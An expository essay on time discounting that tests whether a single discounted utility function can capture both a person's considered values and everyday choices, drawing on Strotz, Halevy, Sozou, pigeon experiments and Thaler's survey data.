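# Considered Values and Everyday Choices: Can One Discounted Utility Function Represent Both?

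## The hypothesis that one utility function serves both

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose good and bad effects come at different times, such as how much to save, when to start a tedious job, or whether to take medicine tonight for the sake of one's health in ten years. Much of the work on it, by economists, psychologists and philosophers, concerns people like the following saver. In January she decides to save next January's bonus for a new kitchen the year after. When the bonus arrives, she spends it on a holiday, although nothing unexpected has happened and she has learned nothing new about kitchens or holidays.

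It is not obvious which decision shows what she values. The plan could be her real opinion and the holiday a lapse. Or the holiday could show what she really values, since planning to save a year ahead requires no immediate sacrifice. Or perhaps neither decision settles it, and her values are whatever she would arrive at if she questioned both decisions, and the intuitions behind them, and kept correcting herself until nothing more needed correcting. Her *considered values* are the single coherent set she would reach in this way (philosophers have several theories of how such reflection would go). Her *everyday approximations* are the rougher valuations she uses in routine choices.

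According to the *discounting hypothesis*, there is a utility function f(p, U) in which p is the amount of discounting, or how much less a benefit counts because it comes later. The function f(0, U) closely approximates a person's considered values, and f(x, U), for some x above zero, closely approximates the values she uses day to day. If the hypothesis is true, we can find considered values fairly easily by observing what people choose, estimating the discount, and removing it.

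### The discounted utility model

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent ranks higher. A discount function D(t) is the weight that the agent puts on a benefit arriving after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. Economists combine the two in the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. The value of a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, … , c_T is then

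V = D(0)U(c₀) + D(1)U(c₁) + … + D(T)U(c_T)

where U(c_t) stands for the agent's well-being in period t. In Samuelson's version the weights are D(t) = 1/(1 + ρ)^t, and the single number ρ, the discount rate, carries everything that makes the agent more or less patient.

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise the sum in this formula, and that he disavowed any link between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to evaluate public policy. Under the discounting hypothesis, the formula has the same two uses. With a discount it describes everyday choice, and without one it describes what a person would endorse on reflection.

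His weights are an example of exponential discounting, which reduces a benefit's weight by the same proportion for each equal period of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weights fall steeply over short delays and less and less steeply over long ones, as in D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler formula with a similar effect. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) writes it with a weight of 1 on the present and βδ^t on every later period t. The factor δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and a β below 1 further reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Economists call this extra weight on the present *present bias*. The table shows some weights for a benefit of fixed size.

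| Delay in years | No discount | Exponential (ρ = 0.10) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.444 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.386 | 0.286 | 0.419 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.251 |

In the exponential column, the weight falls by about 9 per cent each year. In the hyperbolic column, it falls by 20 per cent in the first year but only 4 per cent between the twentieth and the twenty-first. In the quasi-hyperbolic column, it falls by a third in the first year and by 5 per cent each year after that.

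These shapes matter because of what happens as time passes, which involves three properties that are easy to confuse. *Stationarity* means that a ranking made at one moment stays the same when both outcomes are delayed by the same amount. *Time consistency* means that the agent keeps the same ranking of two dated outcomes as the dates approach. *Time invariance* means that the agent ranks options by their distance from now in the same way whatever the calendar date. A researcher can test the saver for stationarity in one sitting, by asking her to choose between a holiday now and a kitchen in a year, and then between a holiday in a year and a kitchen in two. To test her for time consistency, the researcher has to wait a year and ask her about the second pair again.

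Suppose the holiday is worth 10 to her and the kitchen 12. With the quasi-hyperbolic weights, the holiday counts for 6.65 a year ahead and the kitchen for 7.58, so she plans to save. A year later the holiday is immediate and counts for the full 10, while the kitchen counts for 7.98, so she books the flight. With no discount, or an exponential discount of 10 per cent, she would choose the kitchen both times. With an exponential discount of 25 per cent, she would choose the holiday both times. No exponential rate would make her plan one thing and do the other. For an agent who weights benefits by their delay, only exponential weights (including zero discount) rule out such reversals in general.

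The example is also evidence against inferring her considered values directly from her plans. She made the January plan with the same discounted weights as the purchase. The plan matches the zero-discount ranking because it did not affect the present moment, and if the kitchen had been worth 10.2, the two would have differed.

### A value, or a setting for applying values

The hypothesis grew out of an argument about the far future on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) argued that exponential discounting, together with some assumptions about physics and knowledge, leads an agent not to care about the future. Exponential weights do shrink quickly: at 5 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away has about one forty-billionth the weight of the same benefit today. Many readers replied that they did care about the future, so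 their utility functions must not contain an exponential discount.

He noticed that this answer assumes the shape of a person's discount function is one of her values. It might instead be a parameter that she uses in applying her values and could have set badly. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against discount rates*, had in effect already taken the second view by arguing for human values without time discounting. In the discussion that followed, one participant offered the discounting hypothesis as something that someone on Yudkowsky's side might believe.

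His rule of thumb for telling a value from a parameter was that anything mathematically wrong is an error and therefore not a value, just as nobody can hold "1 + 1 = 3" as a value. Since non-exponential discounting leads to reversals, he inclined to the view that a person may discount exponentially, or not at all, or be in error. But unlike a false sum, which is wrong at any time, the saver's reversal is a difference between what she wants in one January and what she wants in the next, and calling that an error assumes that such differences are bad. The rule also does not help to choose between exponential discounting and none, since neither produces reversals, and the hypothesis depends on that choice.

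A more basic objection is that, for any fixed p, f(p, U) is just a utility function F(U), so being unsure about p is the same as being unsure about one's utility function, and the word "parameter" adds nothing. This is mathematically correct. The problem is worse if U can change over time. An agent who gives next year's pleasures half weight makes the same choices today as an agent who weights all years equally but will enjoy everything half as much next year, because their choices depend only on the product of weight and utility. Separating the two requires either assuming that U stays the same from year to year, as economists usually do, or finding other evidence, such as what the person says she will enjoy.

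The distinction now amounts only to a prediction. Someone who calls the discount a parameter expects that people who question their judgements will revise the time weights and leave U unchanged. That prediction could turn out false, which would count against the hypothesis.

### What has to stay fixed

As first stated, the hypothesis has almost no content, because a function with a parameter can join any two systems of values. Given systems A and B, we can define f(0, U) as A, f(1, U) as B, and f(p, U) for p between 0 and 1 as a weighted average of the two. Suppose a man thinks on reflection that honesty matters more than comfort, but treats comfort as more important in daily life. We can label the first ranking p = 0 and the second p = 1 and say that both come from a single function, even though nothing in this construction involves time. The only safeguard in the original statement is the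 clause that p "can be interpreted as" the amount of discounting, and that clause needs to be much stricter.

The strict version is that U is the same function throughout and p acts on the time weights alone:

f(p, U) = D_p(0)U(c₀) + D_p(1)U(c₁) + … + D_p(T)U(c_T)

with D₀(t) = 1 at every delay, and with weights that never rise as the delay grows when p is above zero. Now there are things that cannot happen if the hypothesis is true. Take two options that differ only in what they bring at one and the same moment. Both differences carry the same weight, the weight cancels, and the ranking is the same for every p. So if a person's everyday approximations favour an evening at the pub over an evening with a lonely neighbour, and her considered values favour the neighbour, and nothing later hangs on either, then the hypothesis is false of her. A discount cannot reorder things that happen at the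 same time.

Under this hypothesis, disagreements between dated options can also run in only one direction. If everyday choice and considered values differ over two benefits that come at different times, everyday choice must favour the earlier one and considered values the later, because a positive discount can only lower the later benefit relative to the earlier. With pains, everyday choice favours the later one instead. Ericson and Laibson, for example, describe a researcher who agrees to write a referee report while the deadline is far away and then puts it off whenever she can. The hypothesis cannot account for a miser who keeps giving up a large pleasure today for a smaller one later, but who would on reflection have taken the large one, because no positive p applied to undiscounted values would produce that choice.

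We also need to specify how much the x in "some x above zero" may vary between decisions. If each decision may have its own x, then almost any choice of a smaller, earlier benefit over a larger, later one has a discount rate that fits it, and the fit is no evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis is informative when one x, or at least a stable pattern of weights, covers many of a person's choices. The early evidence for this was discouraging. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates, both across studies and within them. They attributed it partly to differences in how researchers elicited the rates, and partly to the assumption that one number could stand for all the considerations that bear on choices over time. Only the second explanation counts against the hypothesis, because a motive that matters for money and hardly at all for health will not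 behave like a weight on delay.

Some of that variation comes from things that should not count as part of p. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. The hypothesis concerns something close to their second notion, *pure time preference*, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Discounting is instrumental when the agent gives later benefits less weight for another reason, such as interest or the risk of not living to enjoy them. John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of the subject in 1834, thought that sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts because their lives were uncertain. That uncertainty should be counted in the probabilities, not in p. If p included it, f(0, U) would be the values of a sailor who ignored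 the chance of drowning, and we have no reason to think he would endorse those values on reflection.

Choices about money need a similar correction. Ericson and Laibson quote Frank Ramsey's 1928 observation that a person who can borrow and lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, since she can exchange one for the other. Her discount rate for money is then r, whatever her discount rate for well-being. Suppose also that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, and that she expects a higher income to let her spend twice as much next year. An extra pound next year then adds half as much well-being as an extra pound today. She therefore looks impatient even if her pure time preference is zero.

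Economists disagreed about the source of impatience long before Samuelson, and part of the disagreement was over whether U stays fixed. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures as smaller than they are. This is very nearly the discounting hypothesis, because the pleasures themselves stay the same and the discounting is an error to correct. Nassau Senior, in 1836, also took equal treatment of present and future as the natural baseline, but he attributed impatience to the pain of abstaining. That pain is real and felt in the present, so an accurate U would include it. William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert held that people care only about their immediate utility, and save because looking forward to a later pleasure is itself pleasant now. On that view, there is no undiscounted concern for the future beneath everyday choices.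 All three accounts can explain why a person saves too little, but only Pigou's leaves U unchanged.

Models of temptation are a modern form of Senior's idea. Ericson and Laibson give the example of someone who picks ice cream over kale for today but kale over ice cream for tomorrow. Under present bias, the person's ranking changes as tomorrow becomes today. In a temptation model, the person's preferences can stay consistent over time while the choices differ, because ice cream is hard to resist only when it is within reach. The same pair of choices may therefore reflect either a discount or an extra disutility that arises only in the moment.

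A discounted utility model that keeps U fixed and adds it up period by period cannot represent preferences about the pattern of a life. Frederick and colleagues point out that it rules out preferring a steady life to a roller-coaster life with the same discounted total, and that it makes tonight's choice between Italian and Thai food independent of what one ate last night. At zero discount, rearranging the years of a life does not change its value, as long as the well-being in each year stays the same. So if somebody, on careful reflection, prefers a life that improves to one that declines, with equal totals, f(0, U) does not capture their considered values. Letting U range over whole lives instead of single periods could accommodate this preference, but then there are no separate dated terms for a discount to multiply, and the link between the two sets of values is lost.

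### Two meanings of "one function"

Even with U fixed, "one utility function" can mean one formula that the agent applies afresh at each moment, measuring delays from the present. It can also mean one ranking of whole histories of the world that stays the same whatever the date. The saver with quasi-hyperbolic weights has one function only in the first sense. She used the same β and δ in both Januaries, but her ranking of kitchen and holiday changed because "now" in the formula had come to refer to a different year.

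An agent can keep a fixed ranking without equal weights or a constant discount rate, as long as the weights are attached to calendar dates. The economist Rasmusen, in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, separates the date t from the delay τ and gives each calendar year its own discount factor. Seen from 2009, consumption in 2010 has the weight δ₂₀₁₀ and consumption in 2011 the weight δ₂₀₁₀δ₂₀₁₁. Seen from 2010, the weights are 1 and δ₂₀₁₁. From either viewpoint, 2011 counts for δ₂₀₁₁ times as much as 2010, so the agent has no reason to change plans, however much the factors differ from year to year. Rasmusen calls this exponential discounting, a broader use of the term than the constant rate in the table. Such an agent is time consistent but fails both stationarity and time invariance, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who measures delay from the present satisfies only time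 invariance.

Weights attached to calendar dates are an odd way to describe people. A saver is impatient about whatever is immediate, and next year she will be impatient about whatever is immediate then. Calendar weights would instead make her impatient about one particular January and indifferent to the next. So everyday approximations look like a formula applied afresh at each moment, while considered values, as a single coherent set, look like a fixed ranking. With exponential weights this difference disappears, because when a year passes every remaining weight grows by the same factor and the order of the options stays the same. With hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic weights, f(0, U) is one ranking, but f(x, U) is a series of rankings, one for each moment, which may contradict each other. The same formula may still generate both, but anyone who compares her day-to-day values with her considered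 values then has to say which day's values are meant.

We must also distinguish a real change of ranking from a change of circumstances. Ericson and Laibson define consistency over preferences that already take circumstances into account. They compare what a person would want at a later date if, for example, her ankle were twisted or a tempting good were out of reach with what she does want when the date comes and the condition holds. If the saver's boiler had broken in December and she had spent the bonus on a new one, she would have changed her plan without changing her values.

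To test the hypothesis on a case, one first has to ask whether U is the same for the person's considered values and her everyday choices. Comparing options that fall at the same moment can often show this. If U is the same, does a weight on delay, with one setting for many choices, explain all of the remaining difference? And does her ranking of the options stay the same as their dates approach, or does only her formula stay the same?

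## A planner whose choices reverse as time passes

The saver's change of mind is an instance of a general problem that the economist Strotz (1956) described in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who chooses a consumption plan for the years ahead, picking the one with the highest utility as he sees it that day. The person is free to reconsider later, and his tastes and means turn out exactly as he expected. Strotz concluded that, in general, the person would not follow the original plan.

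Each day this planner applies the discounted utility model again, measuring every delay from that day. As time passes, the weights change while the rest of the calculation stays the same. Strotz left risk out of the model, so the planner never gets news that would justify a new plan.

Strotz mentions a man who has to ration fresh water on an ocean voyage. Suppose he has 33 litres for three stages that begin on days 0, 5 and 10, his well-being in each stage rises with the logarithm of what he drinks, and he weights a delay of t days by D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t). On day 0 the stages have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the best plan divides the water in those proportions, into 18, 9 and 6 litres. He drinks 18 litres in the first stage, as planned. On day 5 he has 15 litres left, but the second stage now has a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 1/2, so the best division is now 10 and 5. He drinks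 a litre more in the second stage than he had planned, although he has as much water left as he expected and the voyage is the same length. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for a person who keeps revising plans in this way without noticing it.

### Why only exponential weights keep every plan

Strotz proved his result with the calculus of variations, but two dated rewards are enough to derive it. Let a smaller reward worth a arrive first and a larger one worth b arrive d days after it. When the smaller reward is s days away, the agent prefers to wait for the larger one if

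b × D(s + d) > a × D(s), or in other words D(s + d)/D(s) > a/b.

As s shrinks, the right-hand side stays fixed, but the left-hand side, which is the weight of the later date relative to the earlier one, may change. If it is 0.75 at one distance and 0.5 at another, the agent prefers the larger reward at the first distance and the smaller one at the second whenever a/b lies between those numbers. An agent who never reverses, whatever the two rewards are worth, must therefore have the same ratio D(s + d)/D(s) at every distance s.

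At s = 0 the ratio D(s + d)/D(s) equals D(d), because D(0) = 1. Since the ratio is the same for every s, D(s + d) = D(s) × D(d) for all delays. So D(2) is D(1) squared, D(3) is D(1) cubed, and D(½) is the square root of D(1), because two half-days make a day. The same reasoning fixes the weight at every fraction of a day, and since the weights never rise with delay, the weights at all other delays must lie on the same curve. If we write δ for D(1), then D(t) = δ^t. This is exponential discounting, and δ = 1 is the special case of no discounting. Conversely, under exponential weights the ratio is δ^d at every distance, so no reversal can occur. Strotz called this the "harmony case". Someone who in 1956 divides her spending between 1957 and 1958 faces the same decision when 1957 comes, because the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

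An agent with the same hyperbolic weights as the man on the ship, D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t), can choose either 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 15. The table compares her with an exponential discounter whose weights fall by a quarter every five days.

| Day of the choice | Hyperbolic: 10 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 15 on day 15 | Exponential: 10 on day 10 | Exponential: 15 on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
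| 0 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 5.63 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 8.44 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 11.25 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait, is indifferent on day 5, and takes the 10 units on day 10. For the exponential discounter, the later reward is worth 1.125 times as much as the earlier one on every date. When the earlier reward is 10 units on day 10, the hyperbolic discounter changes her mind only if the later reward is between about 13.3 and 20 units. She always prefers the earlier reward if the later one is below that range, and always waits if it is above.

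In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) express the comparison as a rule to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. A reward that rises from 10 to 15 in five days grows by about 8.1 per cent a day, continuously compounded. Seen from day 0, the hyperbolic weights fall by an average of 5.8 per cent a day between days 10 and 15, so waiting is worthwhile. Seen from day 10, they fall by an average of 13.9 per cent a day over the same five days, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

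An agent may also wait and then stop waiting without reversing a choice. Tannira and Bettencourt give the example of an agent who discounts exponentially at 5 per cent a period and can collect a reward that grows by a fixed amount each period. The reward's discounted value is highest at period 20, so she plans from the start to collect it then, and she does.

### Two properties that imply a third

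Strotz's theorem assumes time invariance, meaning that the agent applies the same weights to the same delays on every date. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) made the role of this assumption explicit by proving that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third.

Suppose an agent ranks two dated rewards. She is time consistent if her ranking stays the same when we change the day she makes it but not the days the rewards arrive. She is stationary if her ranking stays the same when we delay both rewards equally but keep the day of the ranking fixed. She is time invariant if her ranking stays the same when we move the day of the ranking and both rewards by the same amount.

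Suppose that on day 0 an agent prefers 15 units on day 15 to 10 units on day 10. If she is time invariant, then on day 10 she prefers 15 units on day 25 to 10 units on day 20. If she is also stationary, she still prefers the 15 units when we move both rewards ten days earlier. So on day 10 she ranks the original two rewards as she did on day 0, which makes her time consistent.

The other two cases use the same steps in a different order. If she is time consistent and stationary, she keeps her ranking on day 10 and still keeps it when we push the rewards back to days 20 and 25. The decision date and both reward dates have then moved by ten days, so she is time invariant. If she is time consistent and time invariant, her ranking on day 10 of the rewards on days 20 and 25 matches her original ranking. Because she is time consistent, she also ranks those rewards the same way on day 0. Delaying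 both rewards equally therefore doesn't change her ranking on day 0, so she is stationary.

The hyperbolic discounter is time invariant but not stationary. On day 0 she prefers 15 units on day 15 to 10 on day 10, but she also prefers 10 units at once to 15 on day 5. Because she is time invariant, on day 10 she will prefer 10 units at once to 15 on day 15, which makes her time inconsistent. A researcher has to assume time invariance to predict this reversal from her answers on day 0. That assumption is not safe, because about half of the students who made time-inconsistent choices in Halevy's experiments had stationary preferences, so their preferences could not have been time invariant.

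Time consistency is much easier to defend than stationarity. The philosopher Schwarz thinks stationarity has no intuitive appeal at all. In one of his examples, a person's preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity because she cares which day it is, but she and her future self agree about whether wine on that day would be good.

### Weights attached to dates

Strotz saw that a person may give a date special weight for two different reasons. Someone might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the date approaches. Strotz thought economists commonly missed the difference because their theories treated the present date as fixed.

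Weights fixed to dates never cause reversals, whatever their shape, so the agent in the example can use the hyperbolic numbers without reversing her choice. If she sets the weight of day 10 at 1/3 and the weight of day 15 at 1/4, and never recalculates them, the rewards are worth 3.33 and 3.75 to her on days 0, 5 and 10, so she waits for the later one. Rescaling the weights on day 10 so that the present counts for 1 does not change her choice, because it triples both values, to 10 and 11.25.

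However, this agent is not time invariant. On day 0, when the weights are 1 and 1/2, she chooses 10 units at once over 15 in five days. If she is first offered the same choice on day 10, she waits for the 15.

The same distinction matters when a group has to choose. Millner (2018) argues that a group whose members discount the future at different rates can make time-consistent choices, and so keep to a plan, if we don't also require time invariance.

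### A risk of unknown size

Few people decide on a weight for each calendar date and stick to it. But an agent who faces a risk and learns about it over time will behave as if she had, even if her weights on day 0 are exactly hyperbolic.

A delayed reward may never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor who defaults and an animal that loses its food store to a raider. If the risk of loss per day is a known constant h, called the hazard rate, the chance that the reward is still available after t days is e^(−ht). An agent who cares only about expected utility should weight the reward by that chance, which means discounting it exponentially.

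Usually, though, she does not know h. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what follows if the risk is constant but the agent is unsure how large it is. He supposed that her initial belief about h has the exponential density (1/k)e^(−h/k), so that she thinks a low risk more likely than a high one and expects k on average. To find the chance that the reward survives for t days, she averages over the possible risks:

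S(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, illustrates this by plotting thirty exponential survival curves, with risks picked at random from this distribution, together with their average. Each curve falls at a constant rate, but the average falls steeply at first, because the high-risk cases drop out early, and then flattens, because most of the remaining cases are low-risk. Said points out that if a deal is still alive after 80 months, the risk is probably low, and the deal will probably survive to month 100.

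With k = 0.2, the agent discounts on day 0 as the hyperbolic discounter does, so she too values the two rewards at 3.33 and 3.75. By day 10 the rewards are still there, so she lowers her estimate of the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the updating rule for a wider family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, which have a shape and a rate. Each day without a loss raises the rate by 1 and leaves the shape unchanged. Sozou's initial belief has a shape of 1 and a rate of 1/k, or 5. After ten safe days the rate is 15, so the expected risk has fallen from 1/5 to 1/15 a day, and the chance that the later reward survives another five days is 1/(1 + 5/15), or 0.75. That reward is then worth 11.25, against 10 for the earlier one, so the agent keeps her plan to wait.

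The hyperbolic discounter, in contrast, gives day 15 a weight of 0.5 when she reaches day 10. If her weights represented risk, she would be ignoring ten days of evidence. The 0.75 also equals the day-0 weight of day 15 divided by that of day 10, so the agent in Sozou's model behaves as if she had attached her weights to dates. Other beliefs about the risk give discount curves of other shapes, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) illustrates with several beliefs that share the same average risk. An agent who updates correctly is consistent whatever the shape of her curve, because she always divides one original survival chance by another.

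Said's conclusion that hyperbolic discounting may be rational after all is right about different choices made on the same day, such as taking $50 now over $100 in six months but $100 in nine months over $50 in three, but not about someone who chooses the $100 today and wants the $50 three months later. Dasgupta and Maskin make this criticism of Sozou's model in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* and note that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" for both patterns.

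They also claim that an agent in Sozou's model should become more resolved to wait as the date approaches, because the risk now looks smaller. In this example, that is true only in absolute terms: the advantage of waiting grows from 0.42 to 1.25 units, but the ratio between the two values stays at 1.125. The ratio is constant because on day 0 the agent had already allowed for the lower risk she would infer if the rewards survived until day 10. She would switch to waiting only if she had failed to allow for this, for instance by treating the average risk of 0.2 a day as certain. She would then have expected a five-day wait to cut the later reward to 37 per cent of its value, and would have planned to take the earlier reward of 10.

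Risk probably does not explain most of the impatience that researchers measure. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals, although other hazards may raise the predicted rates. But even if Sozou's model fits nobody, it shows that a hyperbolic curve measured on one day does not by itself imply inconsistency.

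### Whether a reversal is a mistake

PhilGoetz considered non-exponential discounting an error. In the discussion of *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, one reader replied that it is bad only "if preference reversals are inherently bad".

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that they are. In his example, a person pays a dollar in 2008 to make sure that she will get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010. In 2009 her preference has reversed, and she pays another dollar to get B after all. In the running example, suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 10 units on day 10. On day 0 she would give up as much as 0.42 units to exchange it for the 15 units on day 15. On day 10 she would give up as much as 2.5 units to change back. She ends with the reward she started with, minus what she gave up in the two exchanges, and she never prefers this outcome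 to having the same reward for free.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that a planner who foresees the reversal would not pay. On day 0 she can predict that she would pay to undo the exchange on day 10, so she keeps her money. On day 10 she already has the claim she wants, so she does not pay then either. Strotz had described this policy, which he called consistent planning, as finding the best plan among those that one will actually follow. If she can make the first exchange irreversible, she may pay for it, but then she pays only once and gets something in return. So whether she loses both payments depends on her failing to foresee the reversal as well as on the shape of her discount function.

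The same reader argued that having different goals at different times need not put one's selves in conflict, any more than different people with different goals have to fight. They can bargain, or one of them can make a commitment that a third party enforces. That is possible in principle, but here the agent would have to offer a lot. To make waiting acceptable on day 10, she has to arrange a treat for that day worth at least 2.5 units, on condition that she waits. On day 0, she values this treat at 0.83 units and the change of reward at another 0.42. She therefore gains from the bargain only if arranging the treat means giving up less than 1.25 units on day 0, half of what the treat will be worth when she gets it. Often there will be no such treat, and she will take the 10 units.

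Foresight therefore prevents the waste, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person in this kind of conflict with himself, as long as he takes the conflict into account. He compared the person's successive selves to a family of brothers, each of whom puts his own weights on the welfare of the others. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and every year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Because their weights differ, policy can change when the second brother takes charge without anyone having miscalculated. Strotz also thought that the idea of respecting the consumer's own choice loses its meaning here, because we first have to decide which date's consumer to respect.

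A planner can change its mind without any disagreement between its earlier and later selves. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while a flock of crows may strip the fruit at any time. Blackberries are worth more but usually ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 10, the blackberries are worth 13 and due on day 15, and the crows come at a rate of 10 per cent a day. Suppose also that, on day 0, each fruit has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. The blackberries then have an expected value of about 5.8 and the raspberries 5.0, so the bird does best to watch the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened just before day 10, the values are about 9.1 for the blackberries and 10 for the raspberries, so the bird does best to switch.

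The bird gains by switching because the chance of early ripening has shrunk for both fruits, which is a larger loss for the more valuable one. It could have followed a single policy from the beginning, watching the blackberries at first and changing bushes if they are still unripe near day 10. So its ranking of complete plans has not changed. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution could have built this pattern into animals' and people's urges, which would then mislead them when rewards arrive at unusual times.

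### Which version of the hypothesis remains

If "one utility function" means a single ranking of histories that holds on every date, the theorem refutes the discounting hypothesis for anyone whose weights depend on distance from the present and are not exponential. For the agent in the example, f(0, U) ranks the 15 units above the 10 on every date. But f(x, U), which applies her usual discount, ranks the 15 units above the 10 on day 0, equal to them on day 5 and below them on day 10.

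The theorem is consistent with the hypothesis if "one utility function" means one formula that the planner reapplies each day. Strotz's argument also allows the undiscounted ranking to be her considered values. If she discounts exponentially, the theorem is consistent with both versions of the hypothesis.

However, we cannot tell from consistency alone whether considered values have an exponential discount or none. Strotz suspected that most people start out giving extra weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought this training also changes some people's tastes, so that they come to discount at a constant rate or not at all. If he was right, two equally consistent people could have different discount rates because of their upbringings.

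Sozou's model also poses a problem for finding considered values by estimating a discount from everyday choices and removing it. The agent who is unsure of the risk makes choices on day 0 that fit D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t) perfectly, but she has no pure time preference. She takes 10 units now over 15 in five days because she has an even chance of losing the 15. Setting the fitted discount to zero would reverse her choice, although waiting has an expected value of only 7.5 units. It would ignore a real risk, like the sailor's chance of drowning. Her answers on day 0 cannot distinguish her from a hyperbolic discounter. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask both again on day 10, when they know that the rewards are safe so far, whether they still prefer 15 units on day 15 to 10 immediately.

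## Smaller and sooner or larger and later: reversals in animals and people

Psychologists and economists usually measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and varying how far off both are. If someone prefers the larger reward when both are distant but the smaller one when it is near, and only the delay has changed, they do not discount exponentially. Most of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting consists of such reversals. Far fewer researchers have waited for the sooner date to arrive and then offered the same people the same choice again.

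### Pigeons at a food hopper

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six hungry pigeons over 11 months. A peck on a green key gave the bird two seconds at a food hopper after a delay of s seconds, and a peck on a white key gave it four seconds at the hopper after s + 4 seconds. Each trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the smaller reward halved the bird's food without making the next trial start sooner.

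When s was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. When the experimenters tried delays of up to 12 seconds, every bird came to choose the larger reward on most or all trials, switching at some delay below 8 seconds. If the value of food is proportional to the time at the hopper, hyperbolic weights can produce this switch but exponential weights cannot. With D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and t in seconds, the smaller reward (green key) is worth 1.98 at the shortest delay and the larger reward (white key) 0.80. The two are equal at 3 seconds, and at 12 seconds the smaller is worth 0.15 and the larger 0.24.

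At the end, the experimenters reset s to a hundredth of a second. Four birds returned to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. Those two chose differently between the same options at the beginning and end of the experiment, so their preferences were not time invariant, and no fixed formula for weighting delays describes them. Perhaps months of waiting had changed how they responded to a delay.

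A peck also switched off both keys, so no bird could change its choice while it waited. The experiment shows that pigeons rank two rewards differently depending on how far off they are in time, but it does not show that a bird would give up a larger reward it had already chosen.

### What it means for a hyperbola to fit better

The economist Richard Thaler asked people a similar question in a 1981 questionnaire. As Collins recounts in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Thaler asked how much money they would need to receive later to make waiting as attractive as $15 now. The median answers were $30 for waiting three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. If we treat dollars as units of utility, these answers imply weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15 on the later money.

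The table compares those weights with the exponential curve and the hyperbola that fit them best by least squares. The exponential curve has a continuously compounded rate of 198 per cent a year, and the hyperbola is 1/(1 + 3.44t), with t in years. The figures in brackets are the answers a person would have given if they discounted according to each curve.

| Delay | Median answer | Implied annual rate | Implied weight | Closest exponential | Closest hyperbola |
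|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | 277% | 0.50 | 0.61 ($25) | 0.54 ($28) |
| 1 year | $60 | 139% | 0.25 | 0.14 ($109) | 0.23 ($67) |
| 3 years | $100 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.003 ($5,700) | 0.09 ($170) |

The hyperbola's squared errors add up to about an eighth of the exponential's. An exponential steep enough to come near the three-month answer gives almost no weight to anything three years away. Fitting the exponential to the logarithms of the dollar answers instead gives a rate of about 72 per cent and predictions of $18, $31 and $130, the first two of which are far too low.

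The hyperbola also errs in the same direction, predicting too small an answer at three months and too large an answer at three years. Raising its denominator to a power gives a more flexible "hyperbola-like" curve. With 1/(1 + 8t)^0.63, the predicted answers are $30, $60 and $114. But this curve has two adjustable numbers and only three points to fit, so its close fit is weak evidence for it. In another version of Thaler's question, the median answers were $20 for one month, $50 for one year and $100 for ten years. The implied exponential rate falls from 345 to 19 per cent, but k in a simple hyperbola also falls, from 4 to 0.57.

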